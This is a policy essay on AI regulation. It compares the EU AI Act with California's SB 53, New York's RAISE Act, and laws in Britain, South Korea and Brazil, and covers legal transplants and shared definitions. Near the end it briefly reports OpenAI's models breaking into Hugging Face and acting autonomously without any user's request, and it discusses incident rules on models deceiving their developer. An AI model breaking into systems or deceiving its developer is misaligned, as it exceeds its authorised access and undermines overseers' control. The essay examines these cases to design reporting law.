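In the hiring case, suppose the £100 million loss consists of £20 million that companies spend once to adapt, plus £20 million for each of the four years the legislature takes to repeal the rule. If the law lapses after two years, L falls to £20 million + (2 × £20 million), or £60 million, and pL falls from £40 million to £24 million. That is slightly more than the £20 million cost of a two-year wait, but less than the £33 million cost of a 40-month wait. On the EU's actual timetable, a provisional law is therefore better than waiting, but a permanent law is worse.

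This assumes that two years of the country's own experience would reveal a fault as reliably as European evidence would. It might, if the law requires companies to keep the right records, such as how many applicants each tool rejects and how often recruiters overrule it.

Provisional laws have drawbacks that the formula leaves out. Companies still spend the full £20 million at the start, and those that expect the law to lapse may do the minimum. Every renewal gives lobbyists another chance to oppose the law, and a good rule can lapse because the legislature was too busy to renew it. A milder version keeps the law in force but requires someone to review it. California does this for the definitions in SB 53, and the EU does it for its list of high-risk uses. Automatic expiry suits detailed technical duties, which are the most likely to be wrong or out of date. A review is enough for whistleblower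 protection or incident reports, since a mistake there does little harm and a lapse would cut off the evidence they provide.

### What California and New York learned by acting

California also waited, though not for European evidence. After vetoing SB 1047 in September 2024, Governor Newsom asked three academic and policy leaders for advice. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) takes no position on any bill. It starts from what an international scientific report calls the "evidence dilemma": early measures may prove useless or unnecessary, while waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared.

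Bommasani and colleagues recommend laws that generate evidence. Developers would publish more about their models, outside researchers would get access with legal protection, and someone would collect reports of harm. Legislators would also make it possible to update thresholds or replace the measure they are based on. Such rules would be useful even to a government that doubts the danger, since the evidence could help show that the danger is small.

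The report also argues that evidence includes modelling and history as well as observed harm, because nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know what it would do. The comparison is imperfect, because physicists understand nuclear explosions well, while the report says that some experts expect society-wide harm from AI within months and others not for decades. This much disagreement supports disclosure rules better than strict limits.

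The risks grew while California deliberated. Between the veto and the final report in June 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models were close to being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

Newsom signed SB 53 three months after the report. The law follows much of the report's advice, though it does not require independent evaluation. It probably cost developers little, because the leading ones had already published safety frameworks and smaller ones have to produce only a short report. This estimate is based on the text of the law, because there are no good public figures on what companies have spent.

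The Hugging Face break-in, about seven months after the law took effect, exposed a possible gap in the law's definition of a critical safety incident. Regulators could not have learned this by watching Europe. New York and Illinois use the same definition and now know about the possible gap before their own laws take effect. The public will learn less from the incidents that companies do report, because the state publishes only an anonymised annual summary.

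Legislators and lawyers spent some time on the first version of New York's law before California's wording replaced most of it, which suggests that borrowing a text takes a second state less work than writing one. It is not yet known whether the law's duties make anyone safer, since they start in January.

Neither state's experience is much of a guide to heavier rules. Their laws were low-risk to try because they require little, and a licensing regime or a mandatory standard for hiring tools would be far riskier. California is also home to many of the leading developers, which gives it influence that most governments lack.

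### The British argument over timing

Britain's government promised in 2024 to place binding rules on the developers of the most powerful models, but had dropped the plan by 2026. Critics call its present policy "wait and see", but in the Lords debate the minister, Lloyd, said that the government would regulate most AI at the point of use because existing regulators understand their own sectors. The government had asked 19 of these regulators in January 2026 for plans to enable safe innovation with AI. This approach is reasonable for hiring or medicine, but the theft of a model's weights from a developer does not fall within any of those regulators' sectors.

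Europe comes into the debate mainly as a warning. Baroness Alexander, a Labour peer who wants regulation, said that Britain fears impeding growth and points to Europe, where she thinks regulation has damaged innovation. There is much less evidence that the AI Act itself has damaged innovation, since the best-known cases of withheld products mostly concern other laws.

The critics agree that the government should do more but disagree about what. Lord Holmes wants a bill covering every sector. Lord Harper wants a short law requiring existing regulators to apply common principles, passed quickly to avoid the seven years of argument he associates with the Online Safety Act. Lord Tarassenko would make the AI Security Institute an independent statutory body, so that a future government could not quietly close it. Harding prefers a commission like the Warnock committee, which examined human embryology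 in the 1980s. A commission would also take time, but Britain would produce its own evidence in the meantime.

Two parliamentary committees have since pressed the government to act. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, calls for a dedicated AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. Alex Sobel, the committee's chair, said in its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) that no country's current approach is fit for purpose. If Sobel is right, Britain would gain little by waiting to see whether the European model works. In November the business committee listed ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety, including the lack of any power to stop a release. It added that regulation will have to become more flexible to keep pace with the technology, which is an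 argument for laws that are easy to revise.

The UK government has neither committed to legislation nor ruled it out. Narayan (2026) wrote to the business committee's chair on 23 September that the "full range of potential interventions" was under consideration. About two weeks later, Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported that Narayan refused to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Narayan argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. A lawyer quoted by Breese called this an overstatement, because developers that train on unlicensed material risk a lawsuit, but the law does not ban them from developing models. Narayan's argument also does not apply to models trained abroad, which are most of the ones that matter.

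Burnham, who became prime minister in the summer, is waiting for international agreement on common principles rather than for European evidence. On 30 November he indicated that these principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at the G20 summit in November 2027, and the government has set no date for a bill.

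Waiting for an international agreement involves the same trade-off as waiting for European evidence. Britain would avoid passing a law that it later had to rewrite, and an agreed standard might bind American and Chinese developers better than a British statute could. But Britain would go at least another year without powers over frontier developers, and the agreement could be vague or late. In September, President Trump told a United Nations meeting that he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence", hours before Burnham called for global standards at the same meeting, as Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reported. Burnham accepts that governments may have to start on safeguards before the summit.

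How much Britain gains by waiting depends on the kind of bill. A full regime for high-risk uses could well clash with whatever other countries agree, and Europe has yet to gain experience with such rules. A short law that let the AI Security Institute test models before release and made developers report incidents would carry little of that risk, because *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) already proposes independent checks and quick reporting as international principles. Parliament could pass the short law now and schedule a review for the end of 2028. That would be a year after the summit and, if the EU keeps to its new dates, a year after its rules on hiring take effect.

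## Copying the EU rules or being informed by them

If Britain passed a short law on incident reports, Parliament would have to define an incident and set a deadline. The EU has already done both, and a legislature can use a foreign law like this in four ways:

- It can copy the text. Britain would enact the AI Act's definition of a serious incident and the Code of Practice's deadlines word for word.
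- It can adopt only the definitions. Developers would report the same events as in the EU, but on a British timetable.
- It can pursue the same aim by other means, for example by making incident reports a condition of selling AI to the health service.
- It can use the law's record as evidence. Having seen lawyers disagree about what "serious" means in the EU, Parliament would write a more precise definition of its own.

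While the Act was still a draft, Bas, Salinas and colleagues (2024) argued in *The EU AI Act* that it would matter abroad because of the EU's market power and because others could learn from the experience. The second reason doesn't depend on the first, so other governments could learn a lot from the Act even if none of them copied it.

### What happens when a law moves

A legal transplant is a rule that one country takes from another. Transplants have shaped legal systems since antiquity, as Graziadei notes in a handbook chapter, but comparative lawyers began studying them as a field fairly recently. Alan Watson, a Scottish legal historian, made the term popular in 1974. Much of Europe had taken its private law from Rome, many centuries later and in very different societies, and Watson concluded that borrowing is the usual way law changes. If he was right, a country does not need to resemble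 the EU to use its AI rules.

Otto Kahn-Freund, a labour lawyer writing in the same year, was more cautious. He compared some rules to a carburettor, which works in any suitable engine, and others to a kidney, which the new body may reject. He thought rejection was most likely when a rule depends on how a country distributes power. Britain's Industrial Relations Act of 1971, which borrowed from American labour law, fits his warning. Most unions refused to cooperate with it, and Parliament repealed it after three years.

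Teubner (1998), in *Legal Irritants*, considers "transplant" a misleading metaphor. He calls a borrowed rule an "irritant" because it sets off unplanned changes in the law around it. His example is good faith, a continental principle that a European consumer directive brought into British contract law. He expected British courts to give it their own meaning, so that an attempt to unify the law would produce new differences.

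A five-day deadline for reporting stolen model weights is easy to copy because it means the same thing in any country that has an office to receive the report. The EU's duty to report infringements of fundamental-rights obligations is harder to copy because its meaning depends on a country's existing law. Australia, for example, has no national charter of rights, so if it copied the clause, its courts would have to decide which obligations the clause referred to.

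### Why governments imitate one another

Political scientists usually give four reasons why a policy spreads. A government may learn from another's results, compete with it for business, give in to pressure from it, or imitate a country it admires. Charles Shipan and Craig Volden found evidence of all four in a 2008 study of how anti-smoking rules spread among American cities.

Only learning depends on how well the policy has worked, and it cannot explain the first laws and bills that resembled the AI Act. South Korea's parliament and Brazil's Senate both voted in December 2024, before any of the EU's rules applied. They could borrow European categories and reasoning, but they had no European results to study. Even now, only the rules for AI models have produced results.

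### What copying saves

The AI Act took more than three years to get from proposal to adoption. A country that copies it can skip much of that work, but less than it might expect, because the text has to be adapted to local law. As adopted in 2024, the Act had 113 articles and 13 annexes, with references throughout to other EU laws on matters such as product safety and data protection. The country has to find a local equivalent for each of these laws or remove the reference. Copying therefore saves the most work on rules that don't refer to other laws.

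Copying can also give companies a single standard. According to *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026), a credit score produced in Lagos may already raise questions under the Act if a European lender relies on it. If Nigeria copied the EU's wording, the firm that produced the score could use most of the same paperwork for both laws.

A Nigerian firm that sells only at home would get no such benefit, because it would take on European paperwork without gaining European customers. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) argues that EU-style digital rules raise costs and weaken local firms, and calls their spread "regulatory imperialism". Large technology companies help to fund ITIF, but its argument is reasonable for firms that don't export. A common text also doesn't guarantee a common standard, since two regulators can interpret the word "appropriate" differently.

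The third attraction is bargaining power. Britain, Canada, Australia and South Korea have about 190 million people between them, against about 450 million in the EU. A developer might leave one of these four markets to avoid a rule, but would be much less willing to leave all four and the EU. However, copying a text does not commit a government to enforcing it alongside others, and if each regulator acts alone, the developer can still deal with them one at a time.

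### What a copy can get wrong

Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, report concerns that European rules may not fit the social norms, economies and enforcement capacity of developing countries. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* says Peru stands out for following the EU, with two AI laws and 17 bills, but adds that analysts doubt the country has the oversight to make them work. Even the EU has few people to evaluate models, and most countries that copied its rules for models would have fewer.

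A further problem for a country without a frontier developer is that the company it wants to regulate is abroad. Oxford Law Blogs (2024) offers a partial solution, which is to regulate the deployers. The regulator can punish them without foreign help because they are inside the country. Because there are many of them, they are also less likely than a few large companies to lobby together for lenient enforcement, and those that obey the law want their competitors to obey it too. This approach works for a hiring tool used by a local employer, but not for preventing the theft of model weights, because a local deployer can't protect a file on a developer's servers in California.

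Countries that copy the AI Act also copy its mistakes. Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, argue that the Act's product-safety approach gives only limited protection to fundamental rights, and that this weakness would spread with the Act. The problem could be worse abroad, because a country that copied only the AI Act would not get the data protection and equality laws that fill some of the gaps in Europe.

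Copies also go out of date. If a legislature had copied the Act in 2024, its companies would still have to *ensure* that their staff understood AI well enough, a duty that the EU softened in July 2026. The legislature could amend its law to match, but it would have to do so every time the EU changed the Act. This is a reason to copy late, or to copy only short passages that are unlikely to change.

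### The Brussels effect

EU rules can also spread without any foreign legislature copying them. Companies that need access to the EU's large market may find it cheaper to follow its strict rules everywhere than to run separate operations. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for this in 2012.

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) distinguish two forms. In the *de facto* form, companies change what they offer outside the EU, as when a developer gives Canadians a model that it made safer to satisfy the EU. In the *de jure* form, other governments adopt similar rules, as with a Brazilian bill that has a European-style list of high-risk uses. Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, separates both from the direct application of EU law to foreign companies. The Lagos credit score falls under direct application because the lender that uses it is in the EU.

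Siegmann and Anderljung expected EU AI regulation to have a global impact similar to the GDPR's. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* and others predicted a limited Brussels effect. So far, the sceptics' prediction has been more accurate for the de jure Brussels effect. Apart from Peru, CEPA found only Canada and Brazil drafting similar frameworks, and Canada's bill died in January 2025 when the parliamentary session ended.

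The spread of a rule is weak evidence of its quality. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) criticizes Bradford's theory for changing from a description into a claim that Europe ought to set the rules. That is a harsh reading of Bradford, but the warning is useful. A developer may follow an EU rule in Brazil to save money, whether or not the rule suits Brazil.

### Can a developer keep two standards?

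The de facto effect depends on how expensive it is to treat markets differently. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) argued that EU requirements would spread if meeting them cost less than preparing separate evidence for every country. For instance, if a model report stated which version the evaluators tested, how much access they had and which hazards they looked for, a regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could read it instead of ordering another test. Christoph expected this to appeal mostly to countries that import AI. Those building their own industry might prefer to develop local testing skills, even at a higher cost.

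In *The Window Is Closing for the EU AI Act to Have a Brussels Effect*, published in April, Christoph explained why the effect might not happen. As Schwab and colleagues summarise his argument, the GDPR made companies rebuild their systems for storing and processing data, after which a weaker parallel system made no economic sense. With AI, the model is the expensive part, and a company can use the same one everywhere while giving European customers full documentation and everyone else the legal minimum. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where the EU might require changes to the model itself, but only if it specifies them early enough. Otherwise, companies will build a separate compliance system for each jurisdiction, and these will be expensive to unify later.

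Iradukunda takes the opposite view of the Code of Practice in an October 2025 article for the ILINA Program, an African AI safety group. She argues that the Code's safety measures apply to the model throughout, and that customising a model for each market is so expensive that companies that sign the Code use it as their baseline worldwide.

Their positions are closer than they look, because Christoph's exception covers the models Iradukunda is writing about. The remaining question is which safeguards are part of the model. To use invented figures, suppose the EU requires a model to refuse certain biology questions, and refusing them everywhere would cost the developer $10 million in sales outside Europe. If the developer trains the refusals into the model, a second version without them might cost $30 million to train, test and secure, so it will sell the safer version everywhere. If it uses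 a separate filter, switching that off outside Europe might cost only $1 million, so the rest of the world may not get the protection.

The Code's examples of safeguards include both training a model to refuse requests and filtering its inputs and outputs. Iradukunda is therefore right about some measures but not all of them. Protection against theft supports her most clearly, because a thief needs only one copy of the weights, so the developer has to secure every copy. But a developer may test a model once, improve it for everyone, and send the full report only to the EU's AI Office. Canadians would then get the safer model without their government receiving the evidence from the tests.

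Even when a developer follows one standard worldwide, the EU may not be the reason. The leading developers' safety frameworks predate the Code, and California also requires such frameworks.

### Leicht's case against relying on middle powers

In AI policy, "middle powers" usually means advanced economies other than the United States and China. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, argues that safety campaigners should stop trying to use the laws of middle powers, including the EU, to constrain frontier developers. He concedes that the AI Act's weaknesses affect its rules for general-purpose models least, and thinks the Code's safety chapter implements those rules well. But he doubts that the EU could enforce a rule that really hurt a developer, because the developer would ask the US government to step in.

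He also thinks the conditions that helped the GDPR no longer exist. Laws of this kind work best when officials negotiate them quietly and companies adapt before senior politicians take an interest. AI now has the attention of every major government, and the US government watches closely for foreign rules on American technology companies.

Leicht argues that trying does harm even when it fails. Opponents of safety laws in America can dismiss them as European imports, and a middle power that confronts the United States over frontier models uses up influence for a benefit that the whole world shares. He would rather it funded defences against misuse and made sure its own economy gained from AI. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) make the related argument that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

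His prediction about enforcement has not really been tested. OpenAI and Anthropic have answered the Commission's questions, but that is easy to do. A large fine or an order to withdraw a model would be a much stronger test. He also says the EU has repeatedly delayed enforcing the Act, but the model rules started on time. He is unsure how much the Code adds to California's SB 53, but the Commission can demand access to a model or order its recall, and California's law gives the state neither power.

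Leicht's argument is strongest against a small country that copies the EU's rules for AI models and hopes to enforce them alone. It is much weaker against rules on hiring tools, which a country can enforce against its own employers. A duty to report incidents falls between the two. The developer is abroad but has less reason to seek help from Washington, because reporting is a small burden.

### South Korea

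*Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) describes South Korea as the first jurisdiction outside the EU to enact a comprehensive AI law. That law, the AI Basic Act, shares several features with the EU AI Act. It covers the whole economy in one statute and sets stricter duties, such as risk management and human oversight, for sensitive uses. It also sets separate safety duties for systems trained with large amounts of compute and requires foreign providers to appoint a local representative, although under the decree this applies only to larger providers.

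These similarities don't prove that Korea took each feature from the EU. Korean legislators had been introducing AI bills for years, and Korea's compute threshold is the American 10^26, not the EU's 10^25.

Korea also departed considerably from the EU rules. Its Act has a general test of significant impact as well as a list of sensitive uses. It leaves much of the detail to decrees and guidelines, which Völkerrechtsblog calls a weakness because the duties stay vague until those exist. The Act also promotes the industry it regulates, with support for data centres, training data and small firms.

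Korea left out the strictest parts of the EU's rules. Korea's Act bans no uses of AI and does not require an outside body to assess a high-impact system before sale. It has no equivalent of the documentation and copyright duties that the EU imposes on ordinary general-purpose models. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, while the EU's maximum for a model provider is never below €15 million. The Korean government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

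Korea adopted a list of sensitive uses much like the EU's but defined companies' roles differently, which may leave an employer that buys a hiring tool without duties. A rejected job applicant can therefore have less protection than in the EU despite the similar list, a result that fits Teubner's argument.

Korea mostly pursued the EU's aims by other means. Its companies could accept the resulting law, but it may be too weak to change what a large foreign developer does.

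### Brazil

Brazil's Bill 2338/2023 is closer in structure to the EU rules. The version the Senate approved bans some uses, lists high-risk ones and adds duties for general-purpose systems that pose systemic risk. The bill was still in committee in July 2026, according to Schwab and colleagues. They found that Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria all had bills that would make providers evaluate their AI, assess systemic risks and report incidents, a combination no country outside the EU has yet enacted.

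The Brazilian changes mostly concern people's rights and institutions. The bill gives people affected by AI rights such as the right to an explanation and the right to contest a decision. The national data protection authority would coordinate the existing sector regulators, so Brazil would not need a new AI regulator. AI companies would also have to pay for copyrighted works they use in training, which goes further than the EU's requirement to have a copyright policy.

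CEPA counts Brazil among the few countries drafting a framework like the EU's, while ECDPM lists it with India and Japan as developing its own digital rules. Both descriptions are fair, because the bill combines largely European categories with Brazilian institutions. Kahn-Freund would probably have approved, since institutions are the part of a borrowed framework most likely to fail in a new country.

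### Why nine frameworks look alike

CSIS compared nine frameworks for frontier AI. Six were American state bills, two from California and one each from New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts. The others were the safety chapter of the EU's Code, the commitments companies signed at the 2024 Seoul summit, and a proposal by Anthropic.

All nine call for developers to write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, and assess and reduce their models' risks. They differ on which companies have duties, which models and risks the rules cover, and how bad a harm must be to count as catastrophic. CSIS concludes that they agree on how to govern but not on what to govern.

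CSIS thinks a Brussels effect is unlikely to explain the agreement. It points out that the first influential document was Biden's 2023 executive order, and that much the same people then worked on all the frameworks. Yoshua Bengio publicly supported California's SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU's Code. Rishi Bommasani vice-chaired another of the Code's working groups and co-wrote the report that shaped SB 53. Many of the same campaign groups took part on both sides of the Atlantic, and the same few companies commented on every text.

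The EU also drew on international work when it wrote the AI Act. In CSIS's *Advancing the Hiroshima AI Process Code of Conduct*, members of the European Parliament who helped draft the Act said that the G7's 2023 code for AI developers had directly inspired some sections.

The pattern of agreement supports CSIS's explanation. If the American states had copied European law, their statutes would probably include some of its distinctive features, such as the lower compute threshold, the power to designate models or the duty to assess large-scale manipulation. None of the three enacted state laws has any of these. The state laws and the EU rules overlap mostly on what the leading developers were already doing.

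The agreement is weaker evidence that the shared measures work. Six of the nine frameworks are American bills whose drafters learned from one another, and CSIS notes that New York and Massachusetts moved towards SB 53 once it became the benchmark. Two more came from companies or from negotiations with them. CSIS calls the common measures a minimum that everyone could accept. It cites ratings by SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses developers' risk management, in which the best company scored 34 per cent.

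Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, argues that "experimentalist governance" describes the AI Act's influence abroad better than the Brussels effect does, because the Act mostly sets out procedures and leaves a lot undecided. Under experimentalist governance, regulators agree on broad goals, try different methods, compare the results and revise their rules. But few of the EU's results are public, which limits what regulators can compare.

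### Which parts would travel

Other countries can readily adopt a rule that describes the technology or a simple procedure, but a rule that depends on European courts, standards bodies or market power works badly elsewhere. The table applies this test to the main parts of the EU's rules.

| Part of the EU rules | How well it would travel | Best use for another legislature | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
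| The Code's reporting deadlines | Well | Copy the text | They need only an office to receive reports |
| The Code's model reports and security measures | Well | Copy the text | The same models are on sale, and signatories already do the work |
| Definition of a general-purpose AI model | Fairly well | Adopt the definition | It describes the technology |
| Presumption of systemic risk above 10^25 operations | Partly | Keep the right to contest it, but choose another number | The number reflects the models of 2023 |
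| Designation of individual models | Only with an expert regulator | Adopt the aim | A small regulator may have to rely on another's tests |
| Definition of a serious incident | Badly | Use as evidence | Lawyers already disagree about what it covers |
| List of high-risk uses | Partly | Use as a checklist | It omits some uses, such as ranking tenants for private landlords |
| Product-safety assessments and technical standards | Badly | Wait for evidence | They depend on European bodies, and the standards are late |
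| Large fines and recalls | Only with a large market | Pursue the aim by other means | A developer can afford to leave a small market |

Government purchasing is one of those other means. Schwab and colleagues cite a Japanese guideline from June 2026 that specifies the evidence a supplier of generative AI must produce, wherever the model comes from. A ministry that doesn't get the evidence can buy from someone else, which requires no legal power over a foreign developer.

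## How shared definitions reduce inconsistency, and where they fail to

The nine frameworks that CSIS compared set similar expectations for developers but cover different models and harms. Shared definitions can reduce only some kinds of inconsistency, but they are easy to adopt. A government that adopts one is not committed to anything until it attaches a duty to the definition.

Two laws are inconsistent in *scope* when they cover different models or companies. A shared definition removes this inconsistency only if both laws also define its terms the same way. With a common threshold of 10^26 operations, two regulators could still disagree about whether a model is covered if only one of them counted the operations used to generate synthetic data. Exemptions can also reintroduce the inconsistency. New York, for example, exempts universities from a definition it otherwise shares with California.

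Two laws are inconsistent in *duty* when they require different things of the same company. A shared definition makes the difference visible but doesn't remove it. "Critical safety incident" means the same in New York and California, so New York's 72-hour deadline can be compared directly with California's 15-day one. Without a shared definition, even identical deadlines can be misleading. California and the EU's Code of Practice both have a 15-day deadline, but for different events.

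Two laws are inconsistent in *application* when regulators or courts read the same words differently. For example, New York officials could decide that a small model cut down from a frontier model is a "material modification" of it, and so still a frontier model, while California officials decide that it is a new model. Gluck points out that New York's regulator can write rules to implement its act, whereas California relies on recommendations to the legislature to update its definitions. The two readings could therefore diverge without anyone amending a statute. A shared text helps a little, since an American court may find another state's ruling on the same words persuasive, but the court doesn't have to follow that ruling.

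### One developer and five laws

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a model using 2 × 10^26 operations. Within a single year, it releases the model and then loses control of it in an accident that seriously injures someone. Assume that the laws of California, New York, Illinois, the EU and South Korea all cover the developer and that all the duties they impose have taken effect.

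The table counts the different scope tests the developer must run and the documents it must send to an authority, but not documents it only has to publish. It compares New York's current text with the version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025. The figures for Illinois, the EU and South Korea are minimums.

| Law | Scope test under New York's first text | Scope test now | Filings under New York's first text | Filings now |
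|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | California's | California's | 5 | 5 |
| Illinois | California's | California's | 2 | 2 |
| New York | Its own | California's | 2 | 6 |
| EU | Its own | Its own | 3 | 3 |
| South Korea | Its own | Its own | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 4 different tests | 3 different tests | 13 | 17 |

California's five filings are an incident report and four quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. New York's first text required an incident report and a copy of the developer's safety protocol. Its current text requires the same five documents as California's, plus a statement disclosing the company's ownership. New York's move to California's text removes one scope test for the developer but adds four filings. If the EU and South Korea also adopted California's definitions, the developer would need only one scope test but would still have to make at least 17 filings.

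The extra filings add less work than their number suggests. California and New York now ask for the same items in an incident report, so the developer can send one text to both states, and it can do the same with each quarterly summary. It writes six texts for its eleven filings in the two states, whereas under the first version of New York's law it would have written seven texts for seven filings.

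The first text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) had an awkward scope test, which was later removed. A developer had to price the compute in its final training run at average published US cloud rates. On the chips assumed for the start-up in the earlier test cases, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $139 million at $2 per chip-hour, which is above the act's $100 million floor. At any price below about $1.44, the same run would have fallen under the floor.

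JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* advised companies within or near the scope of California's law to plan a separate assessment for New York. The developer in the example is so far above both thresholds that the two tests would have given the same result. A shared definition saves more work for companies close to a threshold.

### The OECD definition of an AI system

The OECD's definition of an AI system has had longer to spread than any definition of a frontier model. It dates from a non-binding 2019 recommendation, which described systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions, a description that fits credit-scoring systems better than chatbots. Member countries revised the definition on 8 November 2023, partly because of generative AI, according to the background notes in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*.

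Under the OECD's revised definition, an AI system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Those outputs now include content, and the system's objectives can be implicit. An explanatory memorandum followed in March 2024 (OECD, 2024), which may be why *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and Tursman, 2026) dates the revision to 2024.

The OECD's definition of AI has spread widely. Sun and colleagues trace its influence on the standards body ISO's AI vocabulary, the risk framework of the US standards agency NIST, and the EU AI Act. The OECD, in turn, took the draft AI Act into account when it revised the definition, and the final Act then moved closer to the OECD's wording. Cavello and colleagues find the revised definition in several American state bills, including Colorado's 2024 law. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which Schwab and colleagues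 call the only binding international treaty on the subject, also uses the OECD's definition.

Even when governments use the same words, their meaning can remain unsettled. The OECD's 2019 explanation described an AI system as having sensors, operational logic and actuators, the parts that act on the world. Sun and colleagues note that, on a strict reading, credit-scoring software would not be an AI system, because bank staff approve or refuse the loan. But the OECD's diagram allowed people to serve as actuators, so the software would count as part of an AI system under that reading.

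The OECD's later documents made the term "AI model" less precise. Its 2022 framework merged "operational logic" into "AI model", and the 2024 memorandum uses "AI model" in five senses, ranging from a representation of the world to any function that turns inputs into outputs. In the memorandum, the OECD accepts that interpretations differ and deliberately leaves liability to each jurisdiction. That is reasonable in a recommendation, but the AI Act has to assign duties according to the boundary between model and system.

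Regulators can also interpret the word "infers" differently. In guidelines from February 2025, the European Commission read the AI Act's version of the definition as excluding some simple statistical tools, such as one that forecasts a price from its past average. Another regulator could apply a nearly identical definition and include that tool.

The OECD definition has given governments a common starting point for deciding what AI is, though they still disagree about borderline cases. It doesn't distinguish frontier models from other AI, since it covers a spam filter as well as a leading chatbot. Eight jurisdictions in Schwab and colleagues' sample negotiated or signed the Council of Europe treaty, but they took on no duty directed at general-purpose models by doing so.

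### How New York adopted California's definitions

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California enacted SB 53. In a memorandum quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, Governor Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that she proposed replacing the entire bill with text nearly identical to California's.

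Legislators then negotiated some of their provisions back in. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) lists the 72-hour deadline, a duty to report based on reasonable belief as well as certainty, more detailed safety plans, and a new state office with broader authority than California's. The table compares the first text with the New York State Senate's version of the amended act (2026).

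| Subject | Text passed in June 2025 | Text that applies from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute, or a model distilled from one for more than $5 million | More than 10^26 operations |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers that have spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
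| Gravest category of harm | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion |
| Reportable events without injury | Stolen weights, failed controls, unauthorised use or unrequested autonomous behaviour, if they show increased risk of critical harm | Mainly deception of the developer that shows increased catastrophic risk |
| Release of a dangerous model | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban |
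| Test records | Detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests | No such requirement |
| Internal use | Counts as deployment, except for work such as training and evaluation | Quarterly summaries of risk |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |

The clearest gain is a common scope. In Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025), Hochul described the result as a "unified benchmark" among leading technology states. Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group, welcomed clearer expectations for companies that operate across state lines, but neither it nor Hochul estimated the savings.

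The public also gained. The first text put duties only on large developers, while the current one requires a short transparency report from every frontier developer. It also lists ten topics that a large developer's safety framework must address, lets the public report incidents, and requires the new office to report annually to the governor and legislative leaders starting in 2028. The casualty threshold is lower, and Gluck notes that California's wording leaves out several conditions that made it harder to attribute a harm to the developer.

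The losses were larger. The first text would have let the state's attorney general ask a court to stop a company from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended act does not ban such releases, and its penalty clause mentions only fines, although Gluck's later comparison still lists injunctions.

The revenue test also moved some companies out of the heavier tier. The start-up in the earlier test cases, which had $100 million in revenue and spent about $280 million on compute, would have had to meet every duty under the first text but now has to meet only the lighter ones. City & State adds that developers in countries such as China generally have lower revenue too. Those that belong to large technology groups will still count as large, because the test includes affiliates' revenue.

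Dropping the distillation clause had a limited effect, because the clause would mostly have covered smaller models from companies that the act already regulated. At $2 a chip-hour, $5 million pays for about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, 15 times what the small student model in the earlier test case used. An outside firm would also have needed to spend $100 million in total before it had any duties.

The change to the definition of a reportable incident mattered soonest. New York's first text would have taken effect in March 2026, four months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. It covered a frontier model that acted on its own in ways no user had requested, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of increased risk of critical harm. Under California's definition, such an event is reportable mainly if the models deceived OpenAI, but New York's first text did not require anyone to show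 deception. New York would probably have had a good claim to a report within 72 hours, though OpenAI could have disputed the evidence of increased risk, and outsiders don't know whether its models passed the compute threshold.

Sharing definitions caused only some of these losses. New York could have adopted California's definition of "frontier model" and still kept the ban on release, the test records and the penalties. It lost them because the governor's draft replaced the duties along with the definitions. The narrower definition of "incident", however, itself reduced how much the public was protected.

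### Definitions in twenty jurisdictions

The best source of evidence from beyond the United States is the August 2026 study by Schwab and colleagues. The five researchers examined twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, Britain, Japan, Brazil and Kenya. They read the original texts of laws, guidance, strategies and bills published by 30 July, and recorded any provisions on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. They also recorded where a thorough search found nothing in one of these areas. Outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction.

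Of the 101 instruments in the study, 42 define general-purpose AI or something close to it, such as generative AI. Such definitions are less common in binding instruments (5 of 20, or 25 per cent) than in non-binding ones (37 of 81, or about 46 per cent). The five binding instruments that have one are the EU AI Act, South Korea's AI Basic Act and its decree, an Australian online safety standard, and a Brazilian resolution on the use of AI in courts. Schwab and colleagues conclude that governments are most precise in the instruments where definitions have the least effect.

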